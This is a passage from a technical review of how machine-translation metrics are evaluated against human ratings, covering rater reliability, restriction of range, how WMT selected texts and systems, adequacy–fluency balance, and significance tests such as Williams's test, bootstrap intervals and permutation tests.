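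Proietti and colleagues do not conclude that metrics evaluate text as well as people do, because acc\*eq favours continuous scores, as the experiments with added noise had shown, and human raters give discrete ones. They also suspect that some of the ratings were poor. In the 2023 English–German data, most of the sets of human ratings shared a system-level rank cluster with BLEU, and few people would consider BLEU's scores as good as professional translators' ratings.

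The texts may also have been too easy. On English–Spanish, the candidate sentinel, which never sees the source, tied with the human ESA ratings at system level and beat them on acc\*eq. If a metric that can judge little beyond fluency does as well as a translator, the translations may differ mainly in minor points of fluency, and comparing metrics on them is then a weak test of whether a metric can detect a wrong meaning.

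Their most serious objection is that a metric may win by imitating the particular people who produced the standard. They cite a metric that was explicitly trained to match the raters and reached exceptionally high agreement. This breaks the assumption behind the attenuation formula. If the standard comes from a rater who ignores awkward style, a metric trained on that rater's earlier work will learn to ignore it too. The two then share an error, and an independent translator who marks awkward style will agree with the standard less than the metric does, even if the translator is right.

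### Does a better statistic put people back on top?

DiIanni and Deutsch suggest that part of the problem lies in acc-eq. They ranked WMT's second and third rounds of MQM ratings among the metrics on the 2023 English–German data, without restricting it to separate groups of raters:

| Statistic | Second human round (rank) | Third human round (rank) | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| acc-eq | 0.586 (5) | 0.577 (8) | 0.604 |
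| Within-segment Pearson | 0.490 (9) | 0.459 (15) | 0.543 |
| Pooled Pearson | 0.656 (4) | 0.722 (1) | 0.695 |
| PDP | 0.568 (1) | 0.548 (2) | 0.501 |

PDP is the only one of the four that ranks both rounds of human ratings first. It also ranks them higher than acc-eq does on Chinese–English. DiIanni and Deutsch count this in favour of PDP because they assume that people rate translations better than metrics do.

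The attenuation formula gives reason to doubt that assumption. A very accurate metric should rank above a single noisy rater, and a statistic that always ranked the human first would be wrong in that case. The result better supports the narrower claim that translators agree more about serious errors than about small ones, since serious errors count for much more under PDP than under acc-eq. The human rounds may also score higher because they use the same penalty scale as the standard, including the same rare scores of −25, and Pearson's r tends to be higher when scores match in size.

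The PDP figures give a rough estimate of how the best metric compares with one person. If the rounds are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between two rounds is their reliability, here about 0.55 to 0.57. One round of human ratings would then correlate with true quality at about 0.75, which is also the score a perfect metric would get against that round. MetricX-23-QE scored 0.501, which suggests a correlation with true quality of about 0.67. On this data, people were still slightly ahead of the best metric of 2023. If some raters worked on more than one round, their shared habits would make the human figure too high.

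Elangovan and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels in their 2024 paper *Beyond Correlation*. In data where people often disagreed about the right label, the judges seemed to match the human majority at least as well as people matched each other. As the share of items with consistent human labels rose, the judges fell well behind. The paper recommends splitting the data by how much the humans disagreed before comparing correlations, since a single figure can hide the items on which people are clearly better.

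### Two ratings per output at WMT 2025

WMT's 2025 campaign collected two independent ratings of each human-rated output in the 14 language pairs it evaluated with ESA. Organisers can average the two ratings to get a more reliable standard, or keep one as the standard and use the other to see how well a person would do. They cannot do both with the same two ratings, because a rating is not independent of an average that includes it.

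The second set of ratings arrived too late for the full analysis, so most of the published results use only the first. The metrics' segment-level scores that year were therefore compared with single ratings, which are noisy.

Lavie and colleagues did use the second set to study catastrophic translations, defined as outputs the first rater scored below 10 out of 100. They looked for the score threshold at which each metric best identified these outputs, and compared the metrics with the second rater. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged outputs that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic outputs that were flagged.

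| English into | Second rater | Best metric |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

In the first three languages, some systems had answered in the wrong language, dialect or script. A person who speaks the language notices this at once, and the two raters mostly agreed, while even the best metric missed many cases or raised false alarms. In the other three, a second translator was at most one point better than the best metric at finding the outputs that the first had condemned, and in Icelandic and Russian was worse. An F1 of 13% for Russian says as much about the raters as about the metrics. (Taking the best of more than 40 metrics for each language also flatters the metrics slightly.)

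### Reliability under contrastive ESA

The 2026 protocol was designed partly to reduce rating noise, and some of the improvement did not depend on showing raters outputs side by side. In a small trial with four systems, Zouhar and colleagues compared standard ESA with a version of the new protocol that showed one output at a time and had clearer guidelines, a tutorial and the stepped, labelled scale. The average gap between two raters fell from 15.9 points with standard ESA to 13.4 with the new version. The time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds, and the stability of the system ranking did not change.

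In their larger trial, a different group of translators used the same one-output version on ten systems, and the gap was 20.0 points. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters and the choice of systems. This difference is larger than the gain from either the new guidelines or showing three outputs at once, so the 17-point figure is unlikely to hold for every language pair at WMT.

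The ratings that WMT has released for 2026 could settle this. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports 383 raters in the release, none of whom supplied more than 3.8% of the annotations. About 19.2% of the rated outputs in the cells it examines have more than one rating, which is enough to estimate reliability separately for many language pairs. The rest have only one, so for most outputs a metric's score is still compared with a single person's judgement.

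Kanojia and colleagues also checked whether differences between raters had distorted a comparison of systems. Their entry, a set of machine-made reference translations, scored 6.4 points below translations written from scratch by people when the same rater had scored both, and 5.3 points below when different raters had. Against machine output that people had corrected, the gaps were 5.1 and 6.2 points, respectively. Differences in how strictly raters scored therefore had little effect on averages over more than a thousand segments, but a segment-level comparison has no such averaging to reduce their effect.

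Metric developers had to prepare for the new ratings without seeing any. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe a prompted language model they entered for score prediction and for WMT's new task of finding error-free segments. They tuned it on older ESA data, where they counted a segment with two ratings as error-free if its average score was at least 85 and at least one rater had marked no errors. They preferred prompts whose accuracy changed little when they moved the cut-off over prompts with a higher peak, because a peak fitted to one group of raters might not hold for other raters or another protocol.

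## Which texts and systems are in the sample

A metric's correlation with human ratings depends on the outputs it scored as well as on the metric. Switching to easier texts, stronger systems or another language changes the correlation, even with the same metric, raters and statistic.

### Restriction of range

Suppose a metric's scores are a linear function of the human scores plus random errors that are equally large for good and bad translations. If the outputs are more alike in quality, the errors stay the same size but the differences in quality shrink, so the correlation falls. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*.

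Let r be the Pearson correlation in the original sample. Let u be the standard deviation of the human scores in the new sample, divided by their standard deviation in the original one. The new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

In the original sample, the human scores account for a share r² of the metric's variance, and error accounts for the remaining 1 − r². Changing the spread of quality by a factor of u multiplies the variance from the human scores by u² and does not change the variance from error. The human scores' new share is u²r² / (1 − r² + u²r²), and the new correlation r′ is the square root of that share.

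For a metric with r = 0.60, halving the spread gives 0.30 / √(0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 0.35. Other cases are:

| Spread of quality | Metric at 0.40 | Metric at 0.60 | Metric at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Unchanged | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Halved | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Quartered | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

A metric with a correlation of 0.35 on one test set can therefore be as good as a metric with a correlation of 0.60 on another. Within one sample, the formula never changes the order of the metrics. If two metrics swap places when the outputs change, something other than range caused it, such as chance or a metric that handles some kinds of output better than others.

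Rating errors make the metric's correlation fall further, because a narrower spread of true quality also makes the ratings less reliable. If the ratings' reliability starts at 0.8, halving that spread lowers it to 0.5, and the correlation drops from 0.60 to 0.29. It would drop only to 0.35 if the ratings had no errors.

### Near-perfect translations

When translation systems are good, metrics have only a narrow range of quality to distinguish. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) counted the translations with no marked errors in WMT's expert-rated data. The share ranged from 19.1% for Chinese–English in 2023 to 63.2% for chat messages translated into English in 2022. In every data set, more than half the translations had no major error.

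They then computed Spearman correlations on the 2023 English–German data pooled, within segments, and within only the high-quality segments, where no translation had a major error. To rule out sample size as a cause of any drop in correlation, they calculated the pooled and ordinary within-segment correlations on random samples the same size as the high-quality set.

| Metric | Pooled | Within-segment | Within-segment, no major errors |
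|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
| chrF | 0.227 | 0.267 | 0.136 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

Every metric does worse on the high-quality segments, as the formula predicts, but the falls are too uneven for restriction of range to be the whole explanation. COMET, XCOMET-XL and GEMBA-MQM start from almost the same within-segment correlation. To produce their final figures, the spread of quality would have to shrink to 40% of its former size for COMET, 50% for XCOMET-XL and 76% for GEMBA-MQM, yet all three scored the same translations. (The formula is only a rough guide here because it applies to Pearson's r.)

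GEMBA-MQM, which runs on GPT-4, is probably better at noticing minor errors. It may also benefit from ties, as MaTESe did, if the average excludes segments where it gives every output the same score.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether metrics give error-free translations a perfect score. They rescaled each metric's scores so that 1 was the best possible and counted 0.99 or more as perfect. Nine of the 15 metrics failed this test. This partly reflects the range of scores each metric produces, since a metric that never goes above 0.95 could still rank error-free translations first.

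Of the metrics that reached 0.99, XCOMET-XL and MetricX rated few flawed translations as perfect, while MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM identified more of the perfect ones. GEMBA-MQM had the best F1 score in every language pair. But it often gave perfect scores to GPT-4's own translations in which human raters had marked errors, so its result depends on how much GPT-4 output the sample contains.

In the 2026 task of finding error-free segments, each team chooses its own threshold instead of using the fixed cut-off. WMT counts a segment as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the rater marked no errors in it. The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's r between two lists of yes-or-no labels. The organisers chose it because they expected one label to be much more common than the other.

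The Matthews coefficient also depends on the sample. A detector that correctly labels 80% of error-free segments and 80% of flawed ones has a coefficient of 0.60 if half the segments are error-free, but only 0.41 if a tenth are.

### Weak translations

According to the formula, adding weak systems to a sample should raise every metric's correlation, but only if the metrics can recognise weak output. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested this in *MSLC25* with six Japanese–Chinese systems, most of them saved early in training, whose output ranged from repetitive nonsense to middling translations. They note that WMT normally tests metrics only on strong systems, although people may later use the metrics on much worse output.

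COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT had difficulty ranking the worst of these systems. UvA-MT uses the average probability that a Gemma 3 language model assigns to the words of a translation. It gave the worst system, whose output was almost entirely unreadable, about the same score as strong WMT entries. This may be because repetitive text can have a high average probability.

Knowles and colleagues had no human ratings for the six systems. They ranked the systems by BLEU, and an author fluent in Chinese checked part of the output. This is enough to tell nonsense from a readable translation, but not to compute a correlation with human ratings. The metrics also scored whole documents for these systems but shorter segments for the WMT entries.

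COMET-22 spreads weak systems over a wide range of scores and strong ones over a narrow range, while chrF spaces systems more evenly. Adding weak systems to the sample would therefore change the two metrics' Pearson correlations by different amounts, even if both metrics ranked every system correctly.

### How WMT chose its 2025 texts

Organisers can choose texts that bring out differences between systems. For 2025, WMT collected translations from 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 from language models and online services. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, say that they concentrated on making the test sets harder. As Lavie and colleagues describe it, the selection had three steps:

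1. A program that estimates from the source text alone how hard it is to translate picked out difficult segments.
2. Automatic metrics scored the translations, and the organisers kept about 20 systems per language pair, with a slight preference for small, open-weight models.
3. The organisers used chrF to compare the systems' translations of each segment with one another. Human raters saw only the half of the segments with the most varied translations.

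The last step removes many of the segments where the systems barely differ, which avoids paying raters to score them when they do little to separate metrics. Removing these segments should also raise within-segment correlations. The resulting figures do not estimate how a metric would perform on a random sample of text.

The results were unusual. Over the 14 language pairs with references, YiSi-1 had the highest average segment-level agreement (0.558), followed by chrF (0.554) and BERTScore (0.553). COMET-22 had 0.539 and MetricX-25 had 0.530. Lavie and colleagues did not establish why, but they mention the difficult sources, longer segments, smaller number of segments, and greater variety of languages and translation quality as possible reasons.

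Selecting segments with chrF may have favoured chrF. When all the translations of a segment have nearly the same characters, their chrF scores against the reference are also nearly the same, and their order is determined by small, incidental differences in wording. The selection removed many such segments. It would also have favoured BLEU and perhaps YiSi-1 and BERTScore, since translations with very similar wording have similar embeddings.

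But the selection also made the test easier for trained metrics, which struggle with near-identical outputs too, so it cannot by itself explain why they fell behind. The unselected segments have no human ratings, so nobody can compute the metrics' agreement on them. Splitting the rated segments by how varied their translations are would allow a partial check of whether chrF's lead shrinks where they vary less.

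### Systems tuned on the metrics

Developers can raise a system's metric scores more than they improve its translations. In *quality-estimation re-ranking*, for example, a system generates many candidate translations and keeps the one that a reference-free metric scores highest. That translation is probably good, but the metric is also likely to overrate it. Using a metric as the reward in training has a similar effect. If a meta-evaluation then includes the same metric, the metric will tend to rank that system too high.

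*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its ranking, based on automatic metrics and made before the human evaluation, may favor systems that use re-ranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. WMT also used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, so such systems may be overrepresented in the human data. The selection also included systems that had produced text in the wrong language or script.

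In 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every system, gradually showing raters less output from the weaker ones. Metrics would then no longer influence which systems enter the sample. Strong systems would also supply a larger share of the ratings, which narrows the range of quality.

To test the effect of tuning, Lavie and colleagues recomputed the 2025 system-level results for a set of mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, whose developers probably did not tune them on these metrics. Their statistic, *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), measures how closely a metric matches human raters' confidence about which of two systems is better.

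| Metric | All systems | Without probably tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |
| UvA-MT | 0.466 | 0.374 |

COMET-22 and its relatives gained the most, as we would expect if developers had tuned on them. GPT-4.1 and chrF, which are less likely targets, barely changed. The candidate sentinel is also an unlikely target, but it has the same base model and some of the same kinds of training data as COMET-22, so tuning on COMET could exploit errors the two share.

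The size of COMET-22's gain is weaker evidence than the pattern. Command R7B, a general-purpose language model prompted as a judge, lost 0.09 when the systems changed, and so did UvA-MT. Removing systems can therefore change a metric's result by more than 0.06 for reasons unrelated to tuning.

Lavie and colleagues did not repeat the test at segment level, but the same bias should lower agreement with human ratings within segments. If developers had tuned 3 of 15 systems on a metric, 36 of the 105 output pairs for each segment would include one tuned and one untuned system, and the metric would be biased towards the tuned system in all 36.

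### The balance of adequacy and fluency

An MQM score combines adequacy errors, which change the meaning, with fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. If the systems in a sample are about equally fluent but differ in adequacy, the human ranking mostly reflects adequacy, and a metric that ignores fluency can do very well. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* made this point about WMT data in 2025. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure the balance between adequacy and fluency and provide a way to change it.

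Let a and f be the lists of the systems' average adequacy and fluency penalties. The balance parameter is adequacy's share of the two variances:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

A β near 1 means that the systems differ mostly in adequacy, and a β near 0 means that they differ mostly in fluency. Consider three invented systems:

| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
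|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and fluent | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| B: accurate but clumsy | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| C: smooth but inaccurate | −5 | −1 | −6 |

The variances are 3.56 for adequacy and 0.89 for fluency, so β = 0.80. A metric that perfectly measures only adequacy has a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the total, and one that perfectly measures only fluency has a correlation of 0.

Shayegh and Kazemi change β by giving the real systems weights that add up to 1. Each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of its weights. Many sets of weights can produce the same β, so their algorithm picks the set closest to equal weighting, which is the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the example, weights of 0.46 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.07 for C bring β to 0.50. Both metrics then have a weighted correlation of 0.61, although only the weights have changed.

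Reweighting reduces the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, it falls from 3 systems to about 2.3 because C now has very little weight.

To check that β works as intended, Shayegh and Kazemi altered real metrics by known amounts, making some versions more sensitive to adequacy and less sensitive to fluency. On all eleven expert-rated data sets, from 2021 to 2024, raising β made the evaluation favour the adequacy-leaning versions more often. The study used a weighted form of SPA, and Pearson correlation gave similar trends.

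Shayegh and Kazemi then compared versions of MetricX and XCOMET at different values of β. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, the ranking of the metrics changed repeatedly, even though the effective sample size never fell below 14 of the 15 systems. On the 2024 English–German data, the ranking was largely stable. Shayegh and Kazemi chose these two data sets to illustrate both outcomes, so the results do not show how often the balance matters.

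No value of β is correct in general, and the same value can favour adequacy to different degrees in different data sets. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest that users write a few pairs of translations in which one translation is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent, and decide which they prefer. They can then adjust β until the evaluation favours metrics that share their preference.

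The adjustment can change β only a little on the 2024 Japanese–Chinese data, because most pairs of systems differ in adequacy and fluency in similar proportions. Metric rankings also change when systems are removed at random, and the balance of adequacy and fluency is not the main cause.

The study works with system averages, but part of its reasoning also applies to single outputs. The variance of a list of numbers is proportional to the average squared difference between its members. PDP uses squared differences between outputs for the same segment, so the aspect with the larger differences should dominate. In acc-eq, every pair counts equally, so frequent small fluency errors can matter more, as the punctuation oracle showed.

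The balance within segments can differ from the balance between system averages. Two systems with the same average adequacy may mistranslate different segments, so their adequacy can differ greatly on those segments. Shayegh and Kazemi did not test reweighting at segment level.

### Several languages and domains in one sample

WMT calculates its results separately for each language pair and averages them with equal weights. Pooling outputs from several languages risks Simpson's paradox, with languages as the groups, because a metric's scores may be scaled differently in each language.

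*XQ-MEval* (2026) measures this problem with translations of known quality. GPT-4o added major errors to human translations of 102 English sentences into nine languages, and native speakers removed unsuitable cases. Combining the errors produced translations with zero to five each. Under MQM, translations with the same number of major errors should have the same score in every language.

The metrics' scores still differed between languages. For translations with one error, the standard deviation of the nine languages' average scores was 2.5% of their mean for COMET-22 and 10.0% for XCOMET-XL. With five errors, it was 7.6% and 28.7%. These percentages depend partly on where zero falls on each metric's scale, so the increase from one error to five within a metric is more informative than the difference between the two metrics.

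*XQ-MEval* corrects for differences in a metric's scoring between languages by normalising its scores within each language, as organisers do with human scores for each rater. With all nine languages pooled, this raised Kendall's τ on single translations from 0.42 to 0.48 for COMET-22, from 0.44 to 0.49 for XCOMET-XL and from 0.44 to 0.45 for COMETKiwi. The correction works because every language in the data has the same mix of quality levels. In WMT's data, some languages have mostly near-perfect translations and others have many bad ones, so normalising would also remove real differences in quality.

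The quality of the references also varies by language. In three language pairs, people had ranked the human reference around the middle of the systems, and Lavie and colleagues compared these with pairs where it had ranked above every system. In the three pairs with weaker references, system-level agreement was 0.15 lower for chrF and 0.16 lower for YiSi-1, but 0.20 higher for Command R7B, which does not use a reference. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the references may not explain the whole gap. Either way, adding or removing a few language pairs can change which metric has the highest average.

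A text's domain, such as news or conversation, can change the range of translation quality in the sample. In the 2022 data that Agrawal and colleagues examined, 60.2% to 63.2% of chat translations had no errors, compared with 42.7% to 51.5% in that year's metrics data, though some of the gap may come from differences in language pairs. Lavie and colleagues say that trained metrics do worse in domains they were not trained on and tend to give lower scores to translations into languages with little training data.

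WMT's 2025 evaluation included *challenge sets*, which research teams build to expose particular weaknesses. Lavie and colleagues report that most correlations with human ratings were below 0.4 on a challenge set covering African languages. Restriction of range is unlikely to explain this, because machine translation into languages with little training data often varies widely in quality, which should raise a correlation. The metrics may be worse at judging these languages, or the ratings may be noisier.

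## Confidence intervals and significance tests for correlations

In the WMT 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* quotes, Gemini 3.6 Flash's PDP of 0.736 is just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (0.735) and the ensemble bytepop_pro10 (0.733). TransRubric, the Tencent team's own metric, reaches 0.744. Other texts, systems or raters would have given slightly different figures, and perhaps a different order. A *confidence interval* shows how much a correlation could plausibly vary. A *significance test* gives a *p-value*, the probability of a gap between two metrics at least as large as the observed one if they were equally good.

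The same report compares TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 pairs of translations. TransRubric agreed with the expert standard on 59.91% of the pairs and ranked fourth of the 11 raters. The percentages correspond to 390 correct pairs for TransRubric and 391, 393 and 399 for the three annotators ahead of it. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of each count would be about 12 pairs, so TransRubric could easily have ranked first or fifth. However, the pairs are not independent, because they come from only 217 source texts.

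### Outputs that share a text or a system

For n independent, roughly normal score pairs, the standard 95% interval around Pearson's r comes from the Fisher transformation:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For a pooled r of 0.50 on the 6,016 outputs of the 2023 Chinese–English data, the formula gives an interval from 0.48 to 0.52. This is too narrow because every source text appears 16 times. If a metric handles an idiom in the source text badly, it will probably mis-score several of the translations, and a strict rater lowers all the scores for that segment. If the 16 outputs of a segment carried no more information than one, the effective n would be 376 and the interval would run from 0.42 to 0.57.

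Outputs of the same system are also related. A metric that overrates one system's style repeats that error on 376 segments, and adding more segments does not reduce it.

The formula has two further problems. A 2021 study of summarisation metrics by Deutsch and colleagues found that human and metric scores were mostly not normally distributed. Also, a within-segment correlation is an average of many coefficients, so it has no single n to put into the formula.

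### Williams's test

Two metrics tested on the same outputs are compared with the same human scores, so their correlations rise and fall together to some extent. *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) points out that testing each correlation separately against zero ignores this. One metric's correlation may differ significantly from zero and the other's may not, yet the difference between the two could still be due to chance.

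They recommend Williams's test, which takes the correlation between the two metrics into account. Let r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the two metrics' Pearson correlations with the human scores, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. Then

$$t = \frac{(r_{13}-r_{23})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{13}+r_{23})^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K = 1-r_{12}^2-r_{13}^2-r_{23}^2+2r_{12}r_{13}r_{23}$$

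A large t means a small p-value, which comes from the t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

Suppose two metrics correlate with the human scores at 0.50 and 0.45 on 400 independent outputs. Their separate Fisher intervals, 0.42 to 0.57 and 0.37 to 0.52, overlap heavily. The test result depends on how similar the metrics are:

| Correlation between the two metrics | t | One-sided p-value |
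|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 0.005 |

Two metrics that correlate at 0.9 with each other make mostly the same mistakes. A sample that lowers one metric's correlation with human ratings therefore usually lowers the other's too, and the gap between them hardly changes. Graham and Baldwin warn against ranking metrics by how many others they significantly beat, because a metric that resembles many of its competitors would significantly beat more of them with gaps of the same size.

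In the system-level results of WMT 2012, the share of metric pairs whose correlations with human ratings differed significantly ranged from 3% for Czech–English to 82% for English–French. No metric had a significantly higher correlation than BLEU in every language pair. For Spanish–English, the metric with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four.

Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, applied the test to single outputs. They collected at least 15 crowd ratings for each of 840 Spanish–English translations from WMT 2013 and computed pooled Pearson correlations for 11 metrics. METEOR (0.484), nLEPOR (0.483) and a sentence-level BLEU (0.465) tied for best because no other metric significantly outperformed them. The test treats the 840 translations as independent. This assumption is more defensible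 here than for a complete score matrix, because the team drew many of the translations at random, so fewer share a source text.

WMT adopted the rule that a metric wins if no other metric significantly outperforms it. According to Wei, this rule produced nine co-winners for Chinese–English at system level in 2017.

Williams's test has little power when correlations are low. Deutsch and colleagues applied it to the system-level German–English results of WMT 2019, where correlations averaged 0.9, and found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. After they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three pairs differed significantly.

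### Bootstrap intervals

The *bootstrap* estimates sampling error from the data themselves, without assuming a normal distribution. To allow for new systems as well as new texts, it works as follows:

1. Draw N systems at random from the N in the data, putting each one back after drawing it. Some systems appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw M segments in the same way.
3. Build new matrices X and Z from the drawn systems and segments, and compute the correlation.
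4. Repeat many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling only the segments gives a confidence interval for the same systems on new texts, while resampling only the systems gives one for new systems on the same texts. A team that adopts a metric will use it on new systems and new texts, so it needs an interval from resampling both.

Deutsch and colleagues checked the versions on three sets of rated summaries: SummEval, TAC'08 (58 systems and 48 inputs) and REALSumm (25 systems and 100 inputs). They split the systems and inputs into halves, computed a 95% interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. Over 1,000 splits, the intervals for the within-segment Pearson correlation of QAEval, a metric based on question answering, succeeded this often:

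| Method | TAC'08 | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resample systems | 72% | 73% | 72% |
| Resample inputs | 70% | 73% | 62% |
| Resample both | 92% | 93% | 88% |

They recommend resampling both, since it comes closest to 95% without the excessive width of the Fisher intervals. But 95% is too high a target for this check, because the held-out correlation also has sampling error. An interval that contained the true correlation 95% of the time would contain an equally noisy second estimate only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, resampling both makes the intervals somewhat too wide, and resampling only one makes them too narrow.

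The resulting intervals for summarisation metrics were wide, especially at system level. For ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference, the 95% interval for Kendall's τ was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC'08 and −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval, so on SummEval the metric may put between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

Resampling systems adds automatic agreements to acc-eq. With 16 systems, about one pair in 16 in a resampled column matches a system with itself. The metric and the humans both tie such a pair, and acc-eq counts the tie as an agreement.

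To compare two metrics, researchers can compute the difference between their correlations on each resample of the data and check whether the confidence interval of the differences excludes zero. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) does this by resampling images. It also trains each learned metric three times from different random starting points, because two training runs of the same metric can differ by more than two different metrics do, and a test on a single run cannot detect this variation.

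### The permutation test

The 2024 study of discriminative power used a permutation test, which randomly swaps two metrics' scores and counts how often the resulting difference in correlation exceeds the observed difference. Researchers first standardise both sets of scores so that they can swap scores on a 0–1 scale with scores on a 0–100 scale. Many statisticians count the observed data as one extra permutation, which keeps the p-value above zero.

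Deutsch and colleagues define three permutation methods, each of which swaps scores between two metrics with probability 0.5. PERM-SYSTEMS swaps all of a system's scores together, PERM-INPUTS swaps all of a segment's scores together, and PERM-BOTH swaps each output's scores independently.

They measured *power*, the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. To get a pair of metrics in which one was certainly worse, they compared ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, with a damaged ROUGE-1 that used only a random part of each summary's words. On SummEval, PERM-BOTH detected the damage more often than Williams's test or a paired bootstrap that resampled both systems and inputs. Williams's test almost never detected it, and neither did the bootstrap at system level.

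BERTScore's within-segment correlation was significantly higher than every other metric's on TAC'08 and SummEval under the PERM-BOTH test, although nearly all the metrics' individual confidence intervals overlapped. Only BERTScore and QAEval consistently beat every version of ROUGE.

PERM-BOTH's high power is a reason to use it only if it rarely finds differences that do not exist, which the simulation did not measure. Suppose two metrics are equally good overall, but one is better on legal texts and the other on dialogue. A test set with slightly too many legal texts will make the first look better. PERM-BOTH swaps single outputs, which breaks up the related results within each segment that swapping whole segments would keep together. The shuffled differences then vary less than the real difference would from one test set to another, so the test finds significant differences too often. The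 interval that treats the 6,016 outputs as independent has the same weakness.

### Rank clusters at WMT 2025

WMT's 2025 evaluation used PERM-BOTH to turn segment-level scores into ranks. As Lavie and colleagues describe it, the procedure for each pair of metrics was:

1. Compute the difference between the two metrics' acc\*eq.
2. Run 100 random swaps and compute the p-value from all the swaps so far.
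3. Stop if the p-value is below 0.02 or above 0.50. Otherwise run another 100, up to a total of 1,000.
4. Call the difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Early stopping saves computation on pairs whose result is already fairly clear. It slightly reduces accuracy, since a pair with an exact p-value of 0.05 has about a 4% chance of stopping as significant after the first 100 swaps. Even after 1,000 swaps, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of 0.007, so a borderline result can change when the organisers rerun the test.

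The organisers then sort the metrics by score and assign ranks from the top. Each metric joins the current cluster unless it differs significantly from a metric already in it, in which case it starts the next cluster. Take three invented metrics:

| Metric | acc\*eq | Significantly different from | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | C | 1 |
| B | 0.55 | neither | 1 |
| C | 0.54 | A | 2 |

B and C have different ranks, although the test finds no significant difference between them. If A's developers withdrew it, B and C would share first place. Metrics with different ranks therefore do not always differ significantly, as Lavie and colleagues acknowledge.

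Small gaps can still be significant. In the 2025 averages, YiSi-1, chrF, BERTScore and spBLEU (a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words) each had its own rank, although only 0.007 separated the first from the fourth. Four other metrics all averaged 0.539, yet two ranked seventh and two eighth. The size of the gaps at the top of the 2026 table, 0.001 to 0.008, is therefore not enough to determine whether they are significant.

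### How many segments, systems and raters

The formula for Williams's test can also be used to calculate how much data a comparison needs. The table gives the number of independent outputs required for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two metrics' correlations with the human scores at p < 0.05 (one-sided), when the better metric's correlation is 0.50.

| Gap between the metrics | Metrics correlate at 0.9 | Metrics correlate at 0.5 |
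|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 370 | about 1,770 |
| 0.01 | about 9,200 | about 43,000 |

Detecting a gap one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many outputs. A real test set needs more outputs than these figures, because outputs that share texts and systems provide less information than independent ones.

Adding segments does not make up for having few systems. Wei recommends at least five systems for a system-level correlation, but with five, r must exceed 0.88 to differ significantly from zero at the usual two-sided 5% level. With 16 systems, r must exceed 0.50.

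Raters matter too. To find out how many ratings a translation needs, Graham and colleagues had crowd workers score the same Spanish–English translations in two separate rounds, then correlated the average of N ratings from one round with the average of N from the other. The formula for averaging ratings, starting from the single-rating figure of 0.41, predicts the results closely:

| Ratings averaged | Measured correlation between rounds | Predicted |
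|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

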